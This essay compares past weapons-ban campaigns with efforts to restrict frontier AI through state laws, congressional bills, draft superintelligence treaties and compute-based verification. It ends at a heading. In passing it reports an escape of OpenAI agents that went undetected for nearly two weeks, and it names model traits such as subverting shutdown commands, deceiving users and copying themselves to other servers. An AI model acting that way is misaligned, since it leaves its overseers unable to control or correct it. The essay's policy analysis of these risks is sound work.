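The EU and several American states have passed binding limits on frontier AI. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first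 violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

These rules impose duties on companies but do not ban any kind of model. Under the state laws, a company may train and release a model of any size if it publishes how it manages the risks, follows those procedures and reports what goes wrong. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, bans the weapon itself, whatever precautions an army takes. The duties make it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, as Google did with its pledge on weapons, because the company's framework is now a legal document. However, the company still chooses most of what it promises.

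In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with the narrower SB 53. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed it. Both governors accepted duties such as incident reporting but not the prohibition. A legislature can also impose these duties without deciding which models are too dangerous to allow, as a ban would require.

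The campaigns described here deserve little credit for these laws. Transformer credits the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act to safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies. The New York and California legislatures had both passed their bills before CeSIA launched the red lines call. Wiener and Encode, a youth organisation that had sponsored SB 53, signed the call, but they were already working on legislation. In New York, much of the public pressure on the governor came from ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project. They organised a letter from parents, some of whom blamed the harms of chatbots and social media for their children's deaths, according to techyes' *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. The landmine campaign had also relied on bereaved and injured people, but these parents were describing harm from existing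 consumer products, while the New York law is about catastrophes.

Companies can claim part of the credit for the Illinois bill. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators modelled it on the other two at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted the same rules everywhere, and that the state senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. Industry was not united. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and others ran advertisements against a sponsor of the New York law. But a company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a state requires one, and it benefits if its competitors must comply too.

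Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that drew opposition from industry, civil society and trade unions, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By early December there were three major proposals, surveyed in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones.

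- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A power to block models is stronger than a duty to publish, but it is not a ban, because the regulator decides case by case and can approve a model once the company has fixed the problem. Schiff's bill comes closest to what the landmine campaigners achieved when they moved the burden of proof to armies. It would require a company to show that its model was safe before releasing it, which the present state laws do not. Approval before release would still not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

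Only one American proposal is a ban in the campaigners' sense. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, compares the penalties of up to 20 years in prison with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The ban would also cover systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down, so it might apply to models much less capable than superintelligence. Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to progress given the Trump administration's support for the industry.

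ControlAI says it is working with legislators abroad on bans like Sobel's. By May 2026 its American staff, equivalent to little more than one full-time employee, had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. Sanders and Casar justified their bill mainly by citing the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. The briefings may have helped legislators understand the escape, but there is no evidence yet that they led to any of the bills.

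## Why some campaigns won restrictions and others did not

Campaigners have not won a ban on superintelligence. After thirteen years, they have not won a treaty on autonomous weapons either, although veterans of the landmine ban built that campaign. Differences in skill probably explain little of this. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) attributes the landmine victory to strong leadership, publicity, arguments from the existing laws of war, and access to governments through the UN, and finds all four in the campaign against autonomous weapons. That campaign had 64 member organisations when the paper was written and has more than 300 now, while the landmine campaign had about 600 in 1996, the year before it won. Because the campaigns were so similar, their different results are more likely due to the weapons themselves, or to where and when governments considered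 them.

| Case | Visible victims | Ease of defining the thing banned | Value to powerful users | Forum where a majority can decide | Sponsoring government | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Many | Easy | Modest in the 1990s | Yes, after leaving the CCW | Canada | After wide use | Binding ban without the largest military powers |
| Cluster munitions | Many | Hard | Moderate | Yes, after leaving the CCW | Norway | After wide use | Binding ban with some exceptions, without the largest military powers |
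| Blinding lasers | Almost none | Easy once narrowed | Low | No | Sweden | Before wide use | Narrow binding ban that the main developers accepted |
| Nuclear weapons | Many, mostly decades ago | Easy | Very high | Yes, through the UN General Assembly | Austria, Mexico and others | Seven decades after first use | Binding ban without any nuclear-armed state |
| Autonomous weapons | Few that anyone can confirm | Hard | High and rising | Not in the CCW | None has hosted treaty talks | Began before wide use | No binding rule |
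| US cities | Few at first | Fairly easy | Low in San Francisco, high in New York | Yes | Not needed; council members sponsored the laws | Often before local use | About twenty local bans, some of them evaded |
| European Union | Few | Fairly easy for live searches | Considerable for police | Yes | The European Commission wrote the bill | Before most police forces used it | Law with wide exceptions |
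| Frontier AI | Few from the feared catastrophe | Hard, unless computing power stands in for danger | Very high | In legislatures only | None for a ban | Before superintelligence, after wide use of current models | Duties on developers, no ban |

Most of these entries are judgments, and the ones about value are the easiest to dispute. The results also don't separate getting a rule adopted from getting the most powerful users to accept it. The nuclear treaty bans nuclear weapons as completely as the landmine treaty bans landmines, but it binds no country that has them. Among the weapons campaigns, only the one against blinding lasers produced a rule that the leading developers accepted.

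### Victims

Horowitz and Macdonald credit casualty figures and pictures of maimed people with shaming governments into acting on mines. The publicity also attracted famous supporters. President Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of mines in 1994, and Princess Diana visited partly cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia. Cluster munitions fit the same pattern. But Clinton's government stayed out of the landmine treaty three years after his call, so victims seem to persuade governments most easily when those governments have little use for the weapon.

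Blinding lasers were restricted even though the ICRC knew of hardly any victims. Its brochure instead showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Campaigners against autonomous weapons similarly used invented victims in the film *Slaughterbots*, which reached millions of people but did not change the position of the governments that wanted the weapons. An analogy or a film can help people imagine a harm, but in these two cases it persuaded only officials who did not much want the weapon.

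Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have described their injuries for decades, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

American cities began to ban facial recognition before the public knew of any wrongful arrest based on it, and most of the wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list came after the wave of bans had ended. Those later arrests have mostly led to rules on how police may use a match. Police could also defend the technology by pointing to victims of crime. New Orleans repealed its ban while murders were rising, and police in Frankfurt can cite a missing girl whom their cameras helped to find. Armies that wanted to keep landmines had no comparable example, because no one can identify a particular soldier whom a minefield saved.

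### Definition

Everyone knew what the ICBL wanted to ban, but "autonomous weapon" could mean different things. Horowitz and Macdonald noted that the term might include homing munitions and other guided weapons that armies already used, while the British government kept it for systems with advanced cognitive abilities. The two concluded that governments would almost certainly have to define autonomous weapons before banning them, whereas governments had agreed to ban mines before agreeing on a definition.

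The cluster munition talks suggest that governments can also commit to a ban before settling a difficult definition of what it covers. In Oslo, they promised to ban the types that cause "unacceptable harm" and then spent fifteen months arguing about which types those were. After making that promise, they would have been embarrassed to end the talks without a treaty.

The talks on autonomous weapons settled the definition first, but that was not enough. The CCW's experts agreed on one in September 2026, and in November Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". For years, the lack of a definition had given reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait, but removing that reason did not change their minds. Nuclear weapons are easier to define than any of the others, and that has not helped the campaign against them either.

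Campaigners can also usually find a simple definition if they accept one that is too narrow, which leaves loopholes, or too broad, which creates more opponents. The laser protocol forbids only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, which leaves out range-finders that may blind by accident. The draft superintelligence treaty limits the amount of computation used in training, which engineers can measure, but the limit would also stop many harmless models.

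### Value to the users

Horowitz and Macdonald think that military value may be the most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons. By the 1990s newer technology could guard borders and slow troops as well as mines did, except perhaps in Korea. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than people and keep working when radio links fail. A state that gave them up might also face an enemy that had kept them. Events so far support this view, since armies now want autonomy most where jamming cuts off their drones.

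Of the six factors, a technology's value to its users best matches which restrictions powerful users accepted. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers when it could find no requirement for them, while no government with nuclear weapons has accepted the treaty banning them. Similarly, in the United States, San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition, which its police said they did not use, while New York's police ran thousands of searches a year and still do.

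Campaigns have sometimes won restrictions on technology that governments or police wanted to use. Britain gave up cluster munitions it had wanted to keep, and European police forces that wanted live facial recognition have had to accept a list of permitted purposes.

A valuable weapon can even create support for a ban. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Britain refused to ratify the agreement. In 1907 the future of aircraft was still uncertain, but Britain feared they would threaten its naval supremacy and wanted to extend the ban. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and expected to gain from it, so they opposed an extension.

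This may reconcile two views of uncertainty. Horowitz and Macdonald treat uncertainty about a weapon's usefulness as an obstacle, while Krause lists uncertainty about policy among the conditions a security campaign needs. Some governments that support rules on autonomous weapons may be reasoning as Britain did in 1907. That may be why Cuba and Pakistan were more receptive than the United States to Russell's warning about cheap swarms of drones.

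### The claim that only useless weapons get banned

Realists, who explain international politics by states' pursuit of power and security, go further and claim that governments ban only weapons without military use, which is not strictly true. Finland and its neighbours found mines useful enough to want them back, and Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. Even the explosive bullets that European governments renounced in 1868 had been designed to blow up ammunition wagons.

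A looser version of the realist argument, that states seldom give up weapons they badly need, fits the cases better. But it can easily become circular, if the only evidence that a state did not need a weapon is that the state gave it up. A fair test needs evidence that the state valued the weapon before the decision, such as orders, stocks or regular use. The US Army had ordered only 20 blinding lasers, which supports the realist argument. Britain held M85 bomblets and defended them until the final conference in Dublin, which counts against the argument.

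Petrova (2018) offers the fullest reply to the realists in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*. She argues that commanders and arms control diplomats used to settle these questions among themselves, until NGOs moved them into public debate. Immanent critique means judging an institution by its own principles. Armies claimed to follow the laws of war and spare civilians, so campaigners compared that claim with what the weapons did. In 2003, for example, an American newspaper headline described a new cluster bomb as "civilian friendly". After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers found that about one in ten of another supposedly safe type had failed to explode.

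In Petrova's account, campaigners can change how useful a weapon must be to excuse the harm it causes, so its usefulness does not decide the outcome in advance. Britain's change of position in Dublin supports this account, since it followed the findings from Lebanon. But it also followed more than a year of diplomatic pressure, and no one can say how much each contributed.

Petrova also answers critics at the other extreme, who think these treaties make war respectable and serve American dominance. She argues that the bans have restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. The claim about restraint was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, because the United States has since sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, approved antipersonnel mines for it and ordered a new cluster shell. The stigma may have made American officials hesitate longer, but it did not stop them once Ukraine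 was short of ammunition.

The effect on outsiders could still be slow. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an article from an American think tank, suggests that the nuclear treaty might strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons and even reduce production if it follows the course of earlier bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. But no great power had built its defence around any of those earlier weapons.

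### Forum and sponsor

The voting procedure best explains whether a rule exists. The landmine and cluster munition talks produced treaties once they left the CCW, which decides by consensus, and the nuclear ban came from a conference that the General Assembly set up. After the review conference of November 2026, Løvold reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the CCW's consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

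Horowitz and Macdonald list UN support among the reasons the landmine campaign succeeded. The UN's CCW talks did give the campaign a place to lobby diplomats, but they also gave opponents a veto. The campaign won only after Canada moved the talks out of the CCW.

The laser protocol is the exception, because it passed in the CCW by consensus after its one declared opponent changed its position. A consensus forum can work if no state is determined to object, and the resulting rule binds the states it most needs to bind. The talks on autonomous weapons have several determined objectors, so moving them to another forum would probably produce a treaty that Russia and the United States ignore.

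A domestic vote also binds its opponents, unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. When San Francisco's supervisors banned facial recognition, the police had to obey the law even though their union opposed it. EU laws likewise bind governments that lose the vote. When 89 states adopted the landmine treaty, however, the United States remained free to lay mines, and no weapons campaign has been able to bind an unwilling user the way these laws do. The power to pass binding laws does not guarantee a ban. EU governments used their votes to obtain exceptions for their police, and California's governor vetoed the legislature's bill on dangerous AI models.

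Every weapons treaty among the eight cases had a government sponsor. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen noted in 2019 that the campaign against autonomous weapons still lacked one. Austria has since come closest, with its resolutions and its conference in Vienna, but it has not invited governments to write a treaty.

Sponsors may matter less than this record suggests. Sweden first proposed the laser ban in 1973 but made no progress for two decades, until the American position changed. Governments are also more likely to volunteer when a campaign already looks winnable and will not lose them an ally, so part of the connection probably exists because likely success attracts sponsors. Campaigns in the American cities needed no government sponsor, because one council member could introduce an ordinance.

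### Timing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately started early. An early campaign faces fewer people with something to lose, but it has no casualties to show, and officials can dismiss it as science fiction. A late campaign has plenty of evidence but must overcome existing stockpiles, military doctrine and habit. The cases don't clearly favor either approach. The landmine campaign started late and won a treaty. The laser and autonomous weapons campaigns both started early, but only the laser campaign has won one.

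The laser campaign did have unusually lucky timing. Norinco's leaflet convinced officials in 1995 that the weapon was real, when the US Army had barely begun to buy its own. The ban on bombing from balloons shows what happens when the period between a weapon becoming credible and armies adopting it ends. That ban expired, the powers did not generally renew it, and in 1911 an Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane.

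Even a flawed early rule may be useful later. The 1868 declaration covered exploding bullets. In the 1890s Britain began making the "dum-dum" bullet near Calcutta, which expands inside the body and causes a similar wound. Britain told critics that the bullet did not explode, but had trouble denying that it broke the spirit of the declaration. The Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899 over British objections, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. By that standard, it is too early to call the talks on autonomous weapons a failure. But early rules do not always become useful in time. Jurists wrote detailed rules on bombing in 1923 that governments never adopted, and all the major powers then bombed cities in the Second World War.

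Governments adopted the laser, landmine and cluster munition treaties between 1995 and 2008, when the great powers had less reason to fear one another than before or since. The study *Changing History* argues that the end of the Cold War cannot by itself explain the turn to humanitarian bans, because powerful states could still block agreements they disliked. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, notes that governments had also adopted such rules before and during the Cold War.

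These are good reasons to doubt that the calm of the 1990s was enough to win the mine ban, but it may still have helped. Five of Russia's neighbours left the treaty once they feared Russia again. The campaigns on autonomous weapons and frontier AI have had to work amid such fear, so any comparison with the 1990s is unfair to them.

### How campaigners choose their targets

All eight cases had a campaign, but most weapons never get one. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) observes that campaigners have ignored at least as many weapons as they have helped to ban, including some just as suitable. She argues that this is because the best-connected organisations decide which subjects the rest take up. She compared the rules on landmines and blinding lasers with two subjects that nobody was then seriously considering, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, according to the abstract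 reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*.

A year later, Human Rights Watch tested Carpenter's theory by taking up autonomous weapons, which other advocacy groups had until then virtually ignored, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. A coalition and UN talks soon followed, as the theory would predict, but a treaty did not. Her work explains well how a weapon gets onto the agenda, but other factors determine what governments do about it afterwards.

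Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who doubt that gatekeepers have so much control, also describe "campaign pathologies". They argue that organisations compete so hard to own an issue that they launch campaigns without the money, staff or political support to win, and draw attention away from other causes. They had the campaign against autonomous weapons in mind, among others.

Some AI issues also reached legislators without the support of the gatekeeper organisations in disarmament. Civil liberties groups won the first American bans on facial recognition. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Amnesty is listed as a signatory of the red lines call, yet two-thirds of the speakers at the General Assembly in 2026 mentioned AI. Governments notice a technology that hacks a health database even if no organisation has endorsed the issue.

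### Restrictions without a coalition

If the campaign model caused the successes, restrictions should be rarer where nobody used it. Three recent examples can be used to test this, though all of them were subject to some outside influence.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said afterwards that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). No coalition had formed to demand this, and there were no victims, no vote and no core group. The agreement probably came easily because neither leader wanted to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. It counts as a voluntary pledge because it has no legal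 force and no way to check compliance.

Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After their meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

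The wording is vague. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision and then spoke only of major operations, which might not cover a single drone choosing a target. A human can also be "involved" without deciding anything, which is why campaigners ask for meaningful control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

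On 20 November, the day Bessent described the understanding, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. So the American government would accept the principle of human involvement in a conversation with its main rival, where it could interpret the words itself, but not in a treaty that other governments had helped to write. Rivals can agree on a limit quickly if both expect to benefit and neither gives up much, which is how arms control has usually worked. The campaigners may still have had some influence, because they had spent more than a decade making "human control" a familiar phrase among diplomats. But the American government had its own reasons for insisting on human control of nuclear weapons, and had made it policy by 2022.

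Campaigns against sexual images made with AI have won binding restrictions. In May 2025 the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images faked with software, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. Child protection groups had campaigned for the law alongside victims, including teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Several large technology companies supported it. The coalition was domestic and did not need a sympathetic foreign government or a different negotiating forum.

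Nearly every factor favoured this law. The victims were young and identifiable, legislators could describe the offence in a sentence, Congress decides by majority, and no army or police force wanted to keep the practice. The act punishes people who publish the images but leaves the image-making software legal, so it required little of the companies that make the software. Critics, including digital rights groups, worried that lawful material would be removed, but their objections barely affected the vote. A campaign with these advantages would probably have succeeded with almost any tactics, and a landmine campaign with as few powerful opponents might have too.

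### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are enough to refute a claim that some condition is always necessary or sufficient, because that takes only one counterexample. Campaigners won the laser protocol, a binding ban, with almost no victims and without a vote. Nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons even though the campaign against them had victims to point to, an easy definition, a sponsor and a majority.

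The eight cases cannot show how much each of the six factors contributes. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. The cases are also not independent. The same people ran the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, and Norway copied Canada's procedure, so those two victories are closer to one success repeated than to two separate tests.

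The choice of cases is another source of bias. All of them had organised campaigns, and most have some connection to disarmament or to AI. The successes exaggerate what the model can do if gatekeepers pick causes they expect to win, while the failures exaggerate its weakness if organisations often rush into hopeless campaigns, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen suggest. The neglected weapons Carpenter describes would help to settle this, but nobody can observe what a campaign against them would have achieved. Hindsight also affects judgements of military value. The mine's value is easy to rate as modest now that more than 160 governments have agreed to do without it, but most officers would have rated it higher in 1992.

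Several of these factors also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A weapon that armies have hardly used has few victims, so campaigns that start early nearly always lack victims. Canada and Norway sponsored the landmine ban and also provided a forum without a veto, so it is impossible to say whether the ban needed a determined government or only such a forum. General-purpose software does many jobs, which makes it both harder to define than a mine and more useful, so campaigns to restrict autonomous weapons and frontier AI face both difficulties. Nuclear-armed states refused a ban on weapons that are easy to define but very valuable, while many states with cluster munitions accepted a ban on weapons that were hard to define but less valuable. This suggests that value matters more than definition, but two cases are weak evidence.

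Comparisons within a case hold more of the background constant. Norway and Finland both border Russia, belong to NATO and had joined the mine treaty, but only Finland left, so something besides the threat must have mattered. The campaign against blinding lasers had the same weapon, forum and Swedish sponsors in January 1995 as in October. Between those months the Pentagon decided that it had no need to blind people, and the protocol passed. But campaigners were also pressing the Pentagon during that time, and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser, so even this comparison does not separate the loss of interest in the weapon from outside pressure and the fear of facing it.

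## What this implies for advocacy on frontier AI

The landmine treaty helped its members even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A ban on superintelligence would do much less good without the United States and China, because their companies lead in frontier AI.

### How frontier AI compares with the earlier cases

The outcomes of earlier campaigns most closely tracked how valuable the technology was to its users, and AI's value counts heavily against a ban. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted them, while Nvidia's shares were worth about $4 trillion when Scher spoke. Those figures measure different things, and he estimates that the AI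 industry is very roughly thirty times larger than the market for the chemicals was. Scher helped to draft a treaty against superintelligence, so he has no motive to exaggerate the obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence would be worthless to its builder, who would die too. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, they accept that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the true odds are far worse. The case for a worldwide ban therefore depends on whether leaders share that estimate, which many AI researchers dispute. The closest precedent is the blinding laser, which the Pentagon gave up partly because its own soldiers might have been targeted with it.

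The industry's structure is more helpful to campaigners. Governments own nuclear weapons, as Scher points out, but private companies build frontier AI, and Congress could bind most of the leading developers with one law.

A ban on superintelligence would also take nothing away from present users, provided that the text separates it from the models they already have.

### How to word a ban

Sobel's British bill defines the systems it would ban by their ability to make the authorities powerless. Suppose a prosecutor suspects that the ban covers a model that a London laboratory has just trained. Evaluators can test whether the model breaks into computers, deceives its users or copies itself to another server, but nobody can safely test whether it could overpower a government. The company's experts will argue that the separate abilities do not show that it could. The prosecutor could prove them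 wrong beyond doubt only after the model had overpowered the government, and by then the courts might no longer function.

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez makes a similar objection in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a reply to *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, which asked whether a vague definition is really a problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Hernandez thinks courts can tolerate an unclear boundary between murder and manslaughter because a mistake there does not end civilisation. She also expects governments to enforce an AI ban with fines, which companies would treat as a cost of business while moving closer to the legal limit. That worry applies less to the American bill, which threatens individuals with prison and companies with what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial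 Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar's bill has the opposite fault of being too broad. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say that current models already do. To act before superintelligence exists, it also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors had announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would outlaw products in daily use. Sanders and Casar may not mind, since they want a pause anyway, but a legislator who would vote to ban superintelligence might not vote to ban ChatGPT.

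A more precise scale might help. In January 2026 Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the best definition was in a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into five levels by comparing it with human abilities (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). Someone would still have to choose the tasks and run the tests, and a company could dispute both.

The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares relies on a number instead, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A weather agency that used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a forecasting model would break the rule, even if the model could only predict the weather. The rule would still allow a company to train a general-purpose model with 9 × 10²³ operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result tenfold each year (an invented rate), then after two years a run of that size would achieve what once took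 9 × 10²⁵ operations, ninety times the limit.

An agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a related draft, describes its thresholds as guesses. It suggests that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher would also ban research into better algorithms. He argues that governments already forbid some research at home, but admits that checking whether other countries obey is a weak point of the plan.

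Hernandez dislikes limits on computing power, which she expects company lawyers to find ways around. She would copy the sharp thresholds of nuclear rules, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and apply them to dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself without help. The comparison is a little too favorable to AI policy. Inspectors try not to lose track of 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that threshold works because plutonium does not change. Nobody will find a way to build a bomb from a few grams of it, whereas engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

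A California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026 would regulate how large AI developers use their computing power, so officials would not have to decide which models are dangerous. Developers would report every month how they divide that power between research, reducing risks and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. But officials would have to decide which calculations count as research, and a company near its cap would have an obvious reason to classify research as something else.

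### Nuclear inspection and other templates

Campaigners can monitor a mine ban from outside because mines leave craters and casualties. A secret training run leaves no such evidence, so most people who draft superintelligence treaties use nuclear inspection as their model instead.

Scher's plan, like the draft treaty, would put AI chips in facilities that inspectors could visit. Small sites are harder to find, but large data centres are easy to find because one of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. New chips would be fairly easy to track because, by his estimate, about three factories make the key component.

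Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Chips that train a large model together must exchange results after every step, while chips that answer customers' questions hardly need to communicate outside their own group. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups, which would cripple large training runs but leave ordinary services working. They could also repeat a small sample of a data centre's recorded work on other chips and check that the results matched. Scher describes this research as early, and better methods of training across distant sites could make slowing the connections ineffective.

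Other treaties offer different parts of a model.

| Template | What a treaty on AI could borrow | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | An agency that inspects sites in dozens of countries | It let five states keep their weapons, but a superintelligence ban has to bind the leaders first |
| American–Soviet arms treaties | Two rivals check each other without a global agency | They counted missiles that governments owned, not private data centres |
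| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A member can ask for an inspection of a suspected secret site | Everyone already saw the weapons as dangerous |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban on developing a whole class of weapon | It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Limits on a few producers and on trade with countries outside | Manufacturers could switch to substitutes |

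Nuclear inspection seems the best template for checking compliance, but it helps less with getting the leading powers to sign. Yudkowsky and Soares would back their treaty with military force if necessary, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear power such as China or the United States could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent.

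### Five routes to a restriction

An AI treaty among middle powers, without the United States and China, would follow the landmine model most closely. Canada and Norway showed that willing governments can write strong rules within two years. The nuclear ban is a less encouraging precedent, because it binds no country that has nuclear weapons. Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, argues that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter unless the United States and China joined.

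He is nearly right about superintelligence, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. If both refused to supply developers outside the treaty, they would hurt countries that had not signed. Taiwan depends on American weapons and the Netherlands on NATO, so neither is likely to cut off supply against Washington's wishes. A middle-power treaty makes more sense as preparation, because it would give larger states a finished text and trained inspectors if they changed their minds.

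Guerreschi wants the two leading powers to agree first. His coalition, named after the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, tries to reach about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump. The blinding laser protocol supports this approach, since it passed once the main objector changed its mind. So does the 2024 understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan is evidence against it, because the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Each government would have to believe that it could verify the other's restraint and that winning the race was dangerous even for the winner. An agreement that rests on one president is also fragile. Transformer notes that Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had been one of safety advocates' main successes in Washington.

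ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban on superintelligence as the first step towards an international agreement. The group argues that a country gains from a ban even if it acts alone, because an uncontrollable system capable of a coup threatens the government that hosts it. Landmine campaigners made a similar case for giving up mines unilaterally, but a domestic ban would still leave the country exposed to a superintelligence built abroad.

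The EU's AI Act and the American city bans on facial recognition support this route, although the repeal in New Orleans and the outside searches in Austin show how such laws can be weakened. An AI company could similarly avoid a law by training its models elsewhere, so the law would have to cover the developer's work wherever its computers were. Britain has a major laboratory in Google DeepMind, but American law covers many more. The California package that includes Becker's bill would also put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

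Narrow bans on particular uses or behaviours have a good record, including the laser protocol and the American law against publishing fake sexual images. But those two took little away from powerful users, and a narrow ban can still forbid something valuable. No government seems to want AI to launch nuclear weapons, while AI companies do value using AI to speed up their research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI alone and thinks Republicans might support it. The bill would be shorter than his first one but would still take away something the companies prize. It would have a better chance if each company feared its rivals' self-improving systems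 more than it valued its own.

Company commitments are the quickest to obtain and the easiest to drop. The best precedent is Microsoft's contract terms on facial recognition, and the worst is Google's pledge on weapons, which it later deleted. Some protesters now ask chief executives to promise to pause if every other company does the same. This condition addresses the complaint that a company that stops alone only falls behind. By September 2026, people in the industry were also calling for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But each company would need proof that the others had stopped, including those in China, and getting it would require outside inspectors and probably a law giving them access.

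### Whether incidents can replace victims

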